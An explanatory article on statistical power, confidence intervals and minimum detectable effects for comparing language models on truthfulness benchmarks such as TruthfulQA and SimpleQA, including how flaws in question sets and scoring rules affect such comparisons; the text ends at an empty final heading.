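# Statistical power and minimum detectable effects in tests of language model truthfulness

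## Truthfulness tests and the statistics behind a reported change

In a truthfulness test, a language model answers a set of questions, and its truthfulness score is the share of answers that count as true under the test's stated scoring rule. Developers use these scores to compare variants, such as two versions of a model or one model under two different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's question). If the old version scores 60% and the new one 63%, the score has risen by 3 percentage points (pp), and the developer would like to conclude that the new version is more truthful.

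The two numbers alone don't show whether the developer is right. Another set of questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores, and many models answer the same question differently on different tries. Medicine and the social sciences have used standard statistical tools for this situation for decades, and two of them matter most here. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a true change of a stated size, and the minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test detects with a chosen power. Both depend heavily on the number of questions. The best-known truthfulness test would often fail to detect a true rise of 3 percentage points.

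### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

The best-known truthfulness test is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The questions draw on common misconceptions to test for what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often give them in its training text. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. Declining to answer counts as truthful, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect truthfulness score.

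How the questions were written and filtered matters for the statistics. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not try on the model first. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who answered a random 250 of them with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. An outside validator who checked 100 questions disagreed with the reference answers on 7%, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the validator's own mistakes.

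The test has changed since 2021. Many people began running it as a multiple-choice quiz that showed the model all the options, and a model can score well on that format by picking the odd one out. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one true and one false answer per question and recommended it over the older multiple-choice formats. They found little evidence that models had been using the odd-one-out strategy, but thought future models might.

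The official file now holds 790 questions, down from 817, in 37 categories. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to 27 original questions that have no hand-picked false answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) also counts 790. *DISCO* (2025) gives 791 and mentions the removal of outdated questions, but its three subsets total 790. Other researchers still use all 817, so anyone checking a published score first needs to know how many questions it covers.

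TruthfulQA is still popular. Namjoo and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard and list several widely used testing packages that include it, but they also found a serious fault in the two-choice version. A simple classifier that never sees the question, and uses only features of the answer such as its length and negations, tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The researchers removed the most affected questions, leaving 476 on which the same classifier does barely better than chance. Separately, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, count TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores bunch too near the top to separate the leading models. Evans and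 colleagues had already judged that the strongest model in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on the two-choice version, while the other models had room to improve.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that is larger than TruthfulQA. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The questions are hard because the facts are obscure, whereas TruthfulQA's questions draw on common misconceptions. One paid annotator wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it independently. The question stayed only if the two agreed and the writer found that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A third annotator then answered 1,000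 of the questions, and the researchers used the results to estimate that about 3% of the set was faulty. A grading model marks every answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best model in the paper's table, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% right.

The original SimpleQA has more redundancy than its size suggests. Haas and colleagues at Google found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, as well as wrong reference answers and a heavy skew toward certain topics. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and named the result SimpleQA Verified. When it was released in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 55.6, on a scale that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Google DeepMind lists the benchmark on its *Evals* page, and the research group Epoch AI also runs it. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA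 Verified* page reports the plain share of correct answers, so its figures are not directly comparable with Google's.

Both tests measure truthfulness (whether an answer is true), not honesty (whether the model says what it believes). *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately. It tests honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and "accuracy" (the paper's term) by comparing those beliefs with the facts.

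### The questions as a sample

The SimpleQA question about the founding date of Motavita, Boyacá, is meant to represent a great many other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this idea by assuming that a test's questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The goal is to learn a model's average score over that whole population, which the test score estimates. Some draws will happen to contain more of the questions that the model gets right, so the estimate has an error, whose size can be calculated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains that this approach lets researchers draw conclusions that should generally hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

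Researchers wrote the TruthfulQA questions rather than drawing them at random, and from the first batch they discarded those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Haas and colleagues likewise preferred questions that three leading models had all got wrong. At most, each set resembles what the same people would have produced by following the same procedure again. An error margin that assumes random sampling covers that kind of variation, but it does not cover the questions that users ordinarily put to a chatbot. The TruthfulQA paper itself stresses that its test covers only a narrow part of truthfulness.

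The assumption also requires independent draws, and the questions about the 119 Colombian municipalities plainly weren't independent. A model that answers one founding date correctly was probably trained on a source that contains others. Clustered questions like these provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

The sampling view is sometimes the wrong one. If a pharmacy has a list of 200 drug warnings that its chatbot must get right, the pharmacist cares only about those warnings, not about a wider population they might have come from. The same is true of a developer who keeps a file of past errors and wants to know whether a new version still makes them. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy,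 which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

The distinction changes the size of the error. When only the exact questions matter, their selection adds no uncertainty, and the only randomness left is that the model may answer the same question differently on another try. The usual margin of error is then too wide, as NIST points out. An artificial example in Miller shows roughly how much. Suppose that a model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. With one answer per question, a third of the variance (the square of the standard error, which the next part defines) comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the randomness of the answers. Removing that third shrinks the margin by about 18%. If the model runs in a mode that always gives the same answer to the same question, its score on the list has no margin of error.

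Which view applies depends on the claim. A developer who announces that a new version is more truthful is claiming more than a better score on 817 particular test items, so the sampling view is the right one for that claim.

### The standard error and the 95% interval

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited questions would give. When every answer counts as either true or false, the formula is short. With p for the truthfulness score, written as a fraction, and n for the number of questions,

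standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a single true-or-false result, a measure of how much that result varies. It is largest when p is one half, where the result is hardest to predict, and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and taking the square root converts it to the units of the score.

A score of 60% on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 817) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

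A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which the average of many independent results closely follows whatever the distribution of the individual results. In the example, the interval is 60% plus or minus about 3.4 pp, or roughly 56.6% to 63.4%. If many people each drew 817 fresh questions from the same population and built an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, but no one could tell from their own sample whether theirs did.

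*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a baseline score of 61.1% on the 817 questions, with an interval from 57.8% to 64.4%. That margin of plus or minus 3.3 pp matches the formula's result.

The same calculation for the other question sets, at a score of 60% throughout, shows what size buys:

| Question set | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
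|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original | 817 | 1.7 pp | ± 3.4 pp |
| TruthfulQA, two-choice | 790 | 1.7 pp | ± 3.4 pp |
| TruthfulQA, cleaned | 476 | 2.2 pp | ± 4.4 pp |
| SimpleQA, original | 4,326 | 0.7 pp | ± 1.5 pp |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 1.5 pp | ± 3.0 pp |
| A random 100 questions from any of these | 100 | 4.9 pp | ± 9.6 pp |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. In the table, both cleaned sets are better tests than the originals but give wider intervals. For SimpleQA, cleaning loses less precision than the table suggests, because the original's figure of 1.5 pp treats near-duplicates as independent questions and is therefore too small.

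The short formula assumes that every score is exactly 0 or 1, but some scoring methods give fractions. TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice scoring, for example, credits a model with the share of probability it assigns to the true answers. For fractional scores, Miller computes the variance directly from the scores of the individual questions and divides it by n. He notes that the short formula tends to give too wide an interval in such cases. The formula is also unreliable when the average score is very high or very low. A model that answers all 817 questions truthfully gets a standard error of zero, even though it could still answer a new question untruthfully.

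The interval accounts for errors from sampling the questions and from randomness in the answers, but not grading errors. A grader who marks true answers as false can move a score well outside the interval, and adding questions won't correct this.

### False positives, power and the minimum detectable effect

The difference between two variants' scores is less certain than either score alone because both scores have error. If the variants answered separately drawn sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two variants that each score near 60% on 817 questions, this standard error is 2.4 pp.

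Suppose first that the two variants are equally truthful. Their measured scores will still differ by chance. Over many repetitions, the measured difference follows a bell curve centered on zero and falls within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. An analyst who reports a difference only when it falls outside that range will therefore be wrong in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. This is the false-positive rate, or alpha. The 5% is a convention, and it is why a difference must reach about 2 standard errors to be called statistically significant. Here that threshold is almost 5 pp. The developer's rise from 60% to 63% is only 1.2 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the true change runs from a loss of 1.7 pp to a gain of 7.7 pp.

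Now suppose the new version really is better, by exactly 1.96 standard errors, which is also the threshold for reporting a difference. The measured difference varies around the true one, so half the time it falls below the threshold and the analyst does not report a difference. Power is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a stated size, so power here is only 50%.

Power reaches 80%, the usual target, when the true difference is far enough above the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors that only one measurement in five falls below the threshold. On a bell curve, one result in five lands more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For 90% power, the extra distance is 1.28 standard errors and the total is about 3.2.

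That multiple of the standard error is the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that a given design detects with the chosen power and false-positive rate. With a standard error of 2.4 pp, the MDE at 80% power is 6.8 pp. Smaller changes can still reach significance, but less often. A true rise of 5 pp would do so in 54% of such comparisons, and a true rise of 3 pp in 24%. Miller gives the general formula, which can also be solved for the number of questions that a chosen MDE requires.

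These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they ignore that the two variants usually answer the same questions. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a paired comparison, which analyzes the question-by-question differences, removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty. Anthropic puts the correlation between the question scores of leading models at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.4 to 1.7 pp and the MDE from 6.8 to 4.8 pp. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* also reports an MDE of 4.8 pp for the full TruthfulQA, and says that effects of 2 pp in either direction are too small to detect reliably.

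A measured difference can be smaller than the MDE and still be statistically significant. In that same study, one method raised the measured score by 3.1 pp, less than the MDE of 4.8 pp, with a p-value of 0.021. If the method made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 2% of the time. The MDE, which should be calculated before running the test, describes how large a true difference must be for the design to detect it at a chosen rate, while significance is calculated from the difference actually measured.

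## Choosing the score and the smallest change worth detecting

An MDE of 4.8 pp is small enough for a developer who would switch versions only for a gain of 10 pp, but too large for one who would switch for 2 pp. So the developer has to decide how small a change still matters before calculating anything. The choice of score comes even earlier, and it can reverse the result of a comparison.

### What counts as a truthful answer

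TruthfulQA counts refusals to answer as truthful, along with true but irrelevant remarks. Because a model can score well under this rule by declining to answer, Lin and colleagues also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it gave information relevant to the question.

The best GPT-3 result falls from 58% truthful to 21% when only answers that are both true and informative count, while the human participant's result falls only from 94% to 87%. Most of the model's truthful answers were therefore uninformative. Changing the prompt had a significant effect on GPT-3's truthfulness but not on its share of true and informative answers. A developer who tracked only truthfulness could have mistaken a more evasive model for a more knowledgeable one.

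SimpleQA counts declined answers separately, so a developer can calculate several scores from one run. Suppose a developer tests two variants on the same 1,000 questions. Variant A gives 600 true and 300 false answers and declines 100 questions. Variant B gives 560 true and 200 false answers and declines 240.

| Score | Variant A | Variant B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: true answers, out of all questions | 60.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 pp |
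| False answers, out of all questions | 30.0% | 20.0% | −10.0 pp |
| True or declined, out of all questions (TruthfulQA's rule) | 70.0% | 80.0% | +10.0 pp |
| False answers, out of attempted questions | 33.3% | 26.3% | −7.0 pp |

B is less accurate than A but makes far fewer false statements. On the combined scale that Google uses for SimpleQA Verified (the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones), A scores 63.2 and B scores 63.6, which is almost the same. Which variant is better depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. If a true answer earns 1 point, a declined one earns 0, and a false one loses c points, A totals 600 − 300c and B totals 560 − 200c, so B wins whenever c is above 0.4. The maker of a quiz game might set c near zero and keep A. For a service that answers questions about drug doses, c is surely well above 0.4.

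Clinical trial planners face the same difficulty and deal with it by naming one primary outcome in advance. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) advises them to consider what matters to patients and other interested groups and whether the resulting trial is practicable. It warns against picking an outcome solely because it needs the fewest participants. A developer has a stronger temptation than a trial planner to report whichever score improved, because every run produces all four scores in the table without extra work. Doing so creates four opportunities for a false positive. If all four scores matter, the usual correction divides the 5% false-positive rate among them, leaving 1.25% for each. If the developer wants fewer false answers without losing much accuracy, the plan also needs a limit on the acceptable loss, called a non-inferiority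 margin.

### Errors among attempted answers

The fall from 33.3% to 26.3% is harder to interpret than the other changes because the percentages have different denominators. Variant A attempted 900 questions and variant B attempted 760, and which questions those were depended on each variant's behavior.

B could have reached its lower rate without improving any answers. The totals in the table would result if B gave the same answers as A but declined 140 more questions, 100 that A got wrong and 40 that A got right. The two variants would then have the same error rate, 26.3%, on the 760 questions they both attempted. B would be better at declining questions it would otherwise get wrong, which may well be worth having. The same totals could also result if B corrected about 50 of A's false answers and declined another 140 questions more or less at random. Distinguishing these cases requires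 the question-by-question results.

The standard error needs different treatment as well. The short formula assumes a fixed number of questions, but a fresh set of 1,000 might have led to 890 attempts by A and 775 by B. Applying the formula to each variant separately also ignores the fact that most of the attempted questions are the same. Resampling whole questions, a form of what statisticians call the bootstrap, takes care of both problems:

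1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every question drawn, take the results of both variants, including any declined answers.
3. Count the attempts and the false answers afresh, calculate the two error rates, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

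The denominators now vary from draw to draw, much as they would across fresh sets of questions, and each question's two results stay together. If B differs from A only in the 140 extra refusals, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 pp and the interval runs from −8.7 to −5.4 pp. Treating the 900 and 760 attempts as independent samples would give a standard error of 2.2 pp and an interval from −11.4 to −2.6 pp.

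Dropping declined questions before resampling would bring back the original problem. A question that A answered and B declined still counts toward A's error rate, so whether a draw includes it changes the difference.

### The flaw in the multiple-choice format

Multiple choice avoids the problem of declined answers because the model has to pick an option, and a simple program can grade the result. But the options may give the answer away. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format with the question hidden.

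The procedure combines two tricks. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another one. A question about whether water can be turned into wine offers both "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" and "Yes, water can be turned into wine". If the Jesus option were true, the other would be too, but only one option is correct, so the Jesus option must be wrong. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, such as the only option that predicts no harm when several others predict injury or death. On the 256 questions that Turner analyzed, picking the odd one out would score 73% by itself, while random guessing would score about 22%. A working version of the full procedure, which used Google's Gemini model to judge the options, scored about 67%.

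TruthfulQA's creators saw a draft of this critique before they released their two-choice replacement. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored similarly on the old and new formats, and concludes that past results were probably valid. It argues that a model exploiting the extra false options should do better when there are more of them, but nearly all the models did better with only two options. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Guessing earns 50% with two options and less with more, so a model that doesn't know the answer gains from the switch anyway. That gain could hide what the model loses when it can no longer exploit the extra options.

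The replacement has other shortcuts besides the opening negations that Namjoo and colleagues measured. They also cite *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question, got 83% right on the two-choice version. That paper proposes removing the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second language model checks whether the answer matches a reference answer. Scoring this way changed the rank of several models and agreed better with human grading. However, it also brings back declined answers and errors by the grader.

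A leak does little harm to a comparison between two variants if it helps both equally, but a change that alters how much a model benefits from the leak can distort the comparison. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to favor answers beginning with "No" would raise its two-choice score even if the model learned no facts. Namjoo and colleagues found that 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set of 476 questions as on the original set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. So the leak probably hasn't seriously distorted comparisons between very different models, but it could still matter when a developer compares two versions of the same model that score 3 pp apart.

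### A difference that is important and realistic

Once the score is settled, the developer can decide how much of a change would matter. Medicine has the most developed guidance on this. Cook and colleagues use the term "target difference" for the difference that a trial should reliably detect, and found that planners often seem to base it on convenience or the research budget. In guidance commissioned by two British public research funders, they say the target should be a difference that at least one interested group (such as patients, clinicians or regulators) considers important. They also want planners to consider whether the difference is realistic, and they think the argument for requiring both importance and realism applies especially to a trial meant to settle a question.

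The smallest change a test is designed to detect should be both realistic and large enough to act on. If a developer plans for a gain of 10 percentage points from a new system prompt, but such changes usually bring 2 or 3, the test will probably be inconclusive. A test with 100,000 questions can detect a gain of half a percentage point, but nobody would act on a gain that small.

Cook and colleagues treat the importance of a difference as self-evident only for deaths and other serious adverse events. For other outcomes, they discuss several ways to establish it, including tying the score to an outcome that people already know how to judge, asking a panel of experts or patients, and comparing costs with benefits. They reject setting the target just above the imprecision of the measurement. A developer who adopts 4.8 pp as the target only because TruthfulQA can detect a change of that size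 makes a similar mistake.

Of these methods, comparing costs and benefits is the easiest to apply to tests of truthfulness. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 500,000 factual questions a month, each false answer costs the company $2 on average in complaints and corrections, and a more careful variant would cost $20,000 a month more to run. The switch pays for itself if it prevents 10,000 false answers a month, or 2% of the questions. The smallest change worth detecting is then a fall of 2 pp in the share of false answers. The weakest assumption here is that the test questions resemble the customers' questions. TruthfulQA's questions are far from typical, so a fall of 2 pp on that test could correspond to almost any change in real use.

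Asking experts to set the threshold also seems feasible. In a psychology conference poster, *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for doing this, and most were able to set one. It is unclear whether experts on truthfulness would arrive at similar thresholds.

Under ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes, planners may base a trial's sample size on the smallest effect that matters clinically or on the effect they anticipate, if that is larger. Doubling the target effect cuts the required sample to a quarter, but makes the test more likely to miss a smaller effect that still matters. For example, if a developer would act on a gain of 3 pp but plans a test with 80% power for the 6 pp they expect, the test has only a 29% chance of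 detecting a true gain of 3 pp.

Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, a guide for psychologists, generally prefers to base power calculations on the smallest effect of interest rather than the expected effect. Nobody knows the true effect in advance, so power for an expected effect depends on a guess. Once the researcher chooses a smallest effect of interest, the chance of missing an effect of that size is known if the other assumptions hold. This seems the better default for tests of language models too. One reason to keep clinical trials small is to spare patients needless burdens, and that reason doesn't apply to test questions.

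Developers often can't choose the number of questions because someone else wrote the test. In this situation, Lakens recommends a sensitivity analysis, which compares the MDE of the fixed sample with the smallest effect of interest. He sharply criticizes sample sizes based on custom. When he began his doctorate in 2005, psychologists commonly collected 15 participants per condition, and nobody could tell him why. Running 817 questions because the test file contains 817 is a similar habit. It does no harm if the test can detect the change that matters. If it can't, Lakens would rather researchers admit that they have no justification for the sample size than invent one.

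### Standard labels and small pilots

Developers who find it hard to name a smallest change worth detecting may turn to conventional effect sizes. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For results that are either true or false, Cook and colleagues give approximate equivalents as odds ratios of 1.44, 2.48 and 4.27, where the odds are the number of true answers per false one. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting score. A model that scores 60% has odds of 1.5, and multiplying them by 1.44 raises the score to 68%, so a "small" improvement is a gain of 8 pp. From 90%, it is a gain of only 2.8 pp. A "medium" improvement would take a model from 60% to 79%.

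The same label can therefore correspond to very different numbers of false answers depending on a model's baseline, and none of the labels accounts for the harm a false answer does. Cook and colleagues call reliance on a standardized effect size alone a last resort. Lakens goes further and wants researchers to stop using Cohen's labels for planning. Cohen himself came to regret them. Lakens suspects that "medium" is common partly because G*Power, a popular program for power calculations, offers it as the default. He is also skeptical of replacing the labels with the average effect in a field, since effects vary widely from one question to the next.

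A small pilot at least tests the right models, but its estimate of the difference between them is imprecise. Suppose a new version is truly better by 3 pp, and the developer first tries both versions on 100 questions. With scores near 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' results, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 pp, so the pilot could easily show a loss of 5 pp or a gain of 10 pp.

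The problem gets worse if the developer only follows up on promising pilots. If the developer runs a full test only after a pilot gain of at least 5 pp, the average gain in the pilots that pass will be 8.3 pp, nearly three times the true gain of 3 pp. A full test planned to detect 8.3 pp with 80% power would have less than a seventh of the questions needed to detect 3 pp, and its power to detect the true gain would be about 17%. Lakens calls this follow-up bias. Journals that mainly publish significant results distort the published record in the same way. In one of Lakens's examples, the sample size calculated from a published effect is 17 participants per condition, but correcting for publication bias raises it to 73.

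Lakens would accept an effect from an earlier study if the study closely resembles the planned one, was large enough to estimate the effect fairly precisely, and would have been reported whatever its result. Pilots are still useful for estimating other quantities, and Cook and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the control group's success rate. A developer can use a pilot to estimate the old version's score, the share of declined answers, and how often the two versions disagree, all of which affect the number of questions needed. These estimates are uncertain too, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with somewhat higher and lower values.

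### Where 5% and 80% come from

The 5% false-positive rate owes much of its popularity to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called it a convenient limit for judging whether a result is significant. Lakens traces the use of 80% power to a preference of Cohen's. Cohen took the 5% convention as given and judged a false positive to be roughly four times as serious as a missed difference, so he allowed a miss rate four times as high, or 20%. He meant the 80% figure for researchers who had no other basis for choosing, and offered it "with the hope that it will be ignored" by those who had one.

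The conventions in medicine are only slightly stricter. ICH E9 gives a false-positive rate of 5% or less and a miss rate of 10% to 20%, which corresponds to power of 80% to 90%. It allows other values where they suit the trial better. It advises keeping the miss rate as low as feasible, especially for trials that would be hard to repeat. The false-positive rate may depend on how plausible the effect was beforehand and how much influence the result will have.

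When a developer tests many changes, the share of reported improvements that are false depends heavily on how likely each change was to work. Suppose a developer tests 100 changes to a system prompt, of which 10 truly bring the target improvement. With 80% power, the tests detect about 8 of them. About 2 of the 90 changes that do nothing will also look like significant improvements, since the 5% false-positive rate is split evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses. Roughly one reported improvement in five is therefore false. If only one of the 100 changes works, about three quarters of the reported improvements are false. A developer in that position needs a false-positive rate well below 5%, and more questions to maintain the power.

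A stricter false positive rate also makes sense when data are plentiful. Lakens describes a company that tests a stress-reduction program on 2,000 employees and cares about effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more. At the usual 5% false positive rate, the chance of missing such an effect is only 0.6%, about an eighth as high. Cohen wanted false positives to be the rarer error. If the company considered the two errors equally serious, it could set both rates at about 1.8%.

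When data are scarce, the same reasoning justifies a higher false-positive rate. For example, a developer may have only the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and want to detect a gain of 3 pp between two versions whose results have a correlation of 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test misses the gain 58% of the time. If a needless switch would be about as harmful as a missed improvement, the developer can set both error rates at about 26%. If switching has no drawbacks and the developer must choose one version, the one with the higher score is the better choice, however small the gap. These looser standards would not support a public claim that the new version is more truthful. To lower both error rates while still aiming to detect a 3 pp gain, the developer needs a more precise comparison, which usually means more questions.

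## Calculating how many questions a comparison needs

A developer who has chosen a score, the smallest change worth detecting and the two error rates also needs the variance of the question-by-question differences between the two variants to calculate the number of questions. The variance is the hard part because nobody knows it before running the test, and a poor guess can easily halve or double the calculated number of questions.

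### Deriving the formula

Suppose both variants answer the same n questions. For each question, subtract the old variant's result from the new variant's, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. The difference is +1 if only the new variant answered truthfully, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if they did equally well. The average of these differences is the measured change in the truthfulness score. If V is the variance of a single difference, averaging over n independent questions divides it by n, so

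standard error of the change = √( V / n ).

Now let δ be the true change that the developer wants to detect, and let t be the smallest measured change that they will report as a real one. Miller derives the formula from two conditions on t:

1. If the variants are equally truthful, the measured change should exceed t in either direction with probability α, the false-positive rate. This puts t at z_α/2 standard errors above zero, where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a rate of 5%.
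2. If the true change is δ, the measured change should fall short of t with probability β, the miss rate. This puts t at z_β standard errors below δ, where z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

The distance from zero to δ is therefore the sum of the two:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √( V / n ).

This is the minimum detectable effect for a test of fixed size. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of questions for a chosen effect:

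n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ².

With a 5% false-positive rate, the squared bracket is about 7.85 at 80% power and about 10.5 at 90% power, so raising the power from 80% to 90% requires a third more questions.

The derivation ignores the chance that a true improvement shows up as a significant loss. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) puts this chance below one in a thousand at 80% power, so leaving it out is harmless.

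### The variance of true-or-false results

When every result is either true or false, V depends on the two truthfulness scores, pA and pB, and on the correlation ρ between the two variants' results:

V = pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) − 2ρ √( pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB) ).

The first two terms are the variances of the separate results, and the last subtracts the variation that the two variants share. If ρ is 0, knowing whether one variant answered a question truthfully doesn't help predict whether the other did. For scores of 60% and 63% and a correlation of 0.5, V is 0.240 + 0.233 − 0.237 = 0.237. When the scores are this close, the simpler expression 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) is accurate enough, giving 0.24 at a score of 60%.

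There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. The squared difference is 1 on a discordant question (one that only one variant answers truthfully) and 0 on every other question, so its average is the share of discordant questions. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

V = share of discordant questions − δ².

When the change is a few percentage points, δ² is negligible, so V is approximately the share of discordant questions. A V of 0.24 means the variants get different results on about 24% of the questions. The other 76% indicate how hard the test is, but not which variant is better.

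McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant questions. Suppose the two versions from the earlier example give these results on TruthfulQA:

| | New version true | New version false |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version true** | 404 | 86 |
| **Old version false** | 110 | 217 |

The score rises from 60.0% to 62.9%. The new version does better on 110 of the 196 discordant questions, and the old one does better on 86. If the versions were equally truthful, each discordant question would be equally likely to go either way, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √196 = 14. The measured gap of 24 is 1.7 standard deviations, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. With 196 discordant questions, the new version would need a net gain of 28 questions, or 3.4 percentage points, to reach significance.

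When there are few discordant questions, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer than approximating it with a bell curve. The two methods can lead to different conclusions even on a big test if the result is borderline. Kotawala compares two open-weight models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with 10,042 questions. One model was right on 295 of the discordant questions and the other on 249. The p-value is 0.049 by the approximate method and 0.054 by the exact one, a difference too small to justify a different decision.

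In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions and a target power of 80%, the approximate test had a median power of 79% and the exact test 76%. Both tests had false-positive rates within about 1 percentage point of 5%. Kotawala also checked the sample-size formula on real data by drawing samples of the calculated size from the question-by-question results of three pairs of models. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. With a fifth fewer questions, power fell to around 70%.

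### What existing tests can detect

The next table gives the MDE for several test sizes, assuming scores near 60%, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. The column for ρ = 0 also applies when each variant answers a separate set of n questions.

| Question set | Questions | MDE at ρ = 0 | MDE at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TruthfulQA category | 21 | 42 pp | 30 pp |
| A random 100 questions | 100 | 19.4 pp | 13.7 pp |
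| TruthfulQA, cleaned | 476 | 8.9 pp | 6.3 pp |
| TruthfulQA, original | 817 | 6.8 pp | 4.8 pp |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 6.1 pp | 4.3 pp |
| SimpleQA, original | 4,326 | 3.0 pp | 2.1 pp |

The last row is too optimistic because of the near-duplicates in the original SimpleQA.

The formula is only a rough guide for changes as large as those in the top row, since a gain of 42 pp from 60% would take the score above 100%. Still, the row shows that a single TruthfulQA category has too few questions to detect an ordinary improvement. A developer who looks through all 38 categories for ones that went up or down will mostly find random variation.

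The formula can be solved for the number of questions needed to detect a chosen effect. The correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 are the lowest and highest in Anthropic's range for leading models. The other assumptions are the same as before, and the numbers are rounded.

| Change to detect | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 1,500 | 1,100 | 750 | 450 |
| 3 pp | 4,200 | 2,900 | 2,100 | 1,300 |
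| 2 pp | 9,400 | 6,600 | 4,700 | 2,800 |
| 1 pp | 37,700 | 26,400 | 18,800 | 11,300 |

The company in the earlier example needed to detect a fall of 2 pp in the share of false answers. If its chatbot answers about 60% of questions truthfully and never declines, the company needs about 4,700 questions at a correlation of 0.5. That is more questions than SimpleQA contains and almost six times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

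Scores further from 50% need fewer questions to detect the same change in percentage points. For independent groups, MRC CBU's lookup table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* gives a sample size of 389 per group to distinguish 50% from 60%, and 201 to distinguish 80% from 90%. But a gain of 10 percentage points from 80% eliminates half of the errors, which is usually much harder than making the same gain from 50%.

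The two scores limit how high the correlation can be. If one variant scores 60% and the other 63%, they must disagree on at least 3% of the questions. The correlation is highest, at 0.94, when the new version keeps every true answer and adds some, so a correlation of 0.99 is impossible with a change of 3 pp. Even at 0.94, the formula gives about 250 questions.

### Estimating the variance in advance

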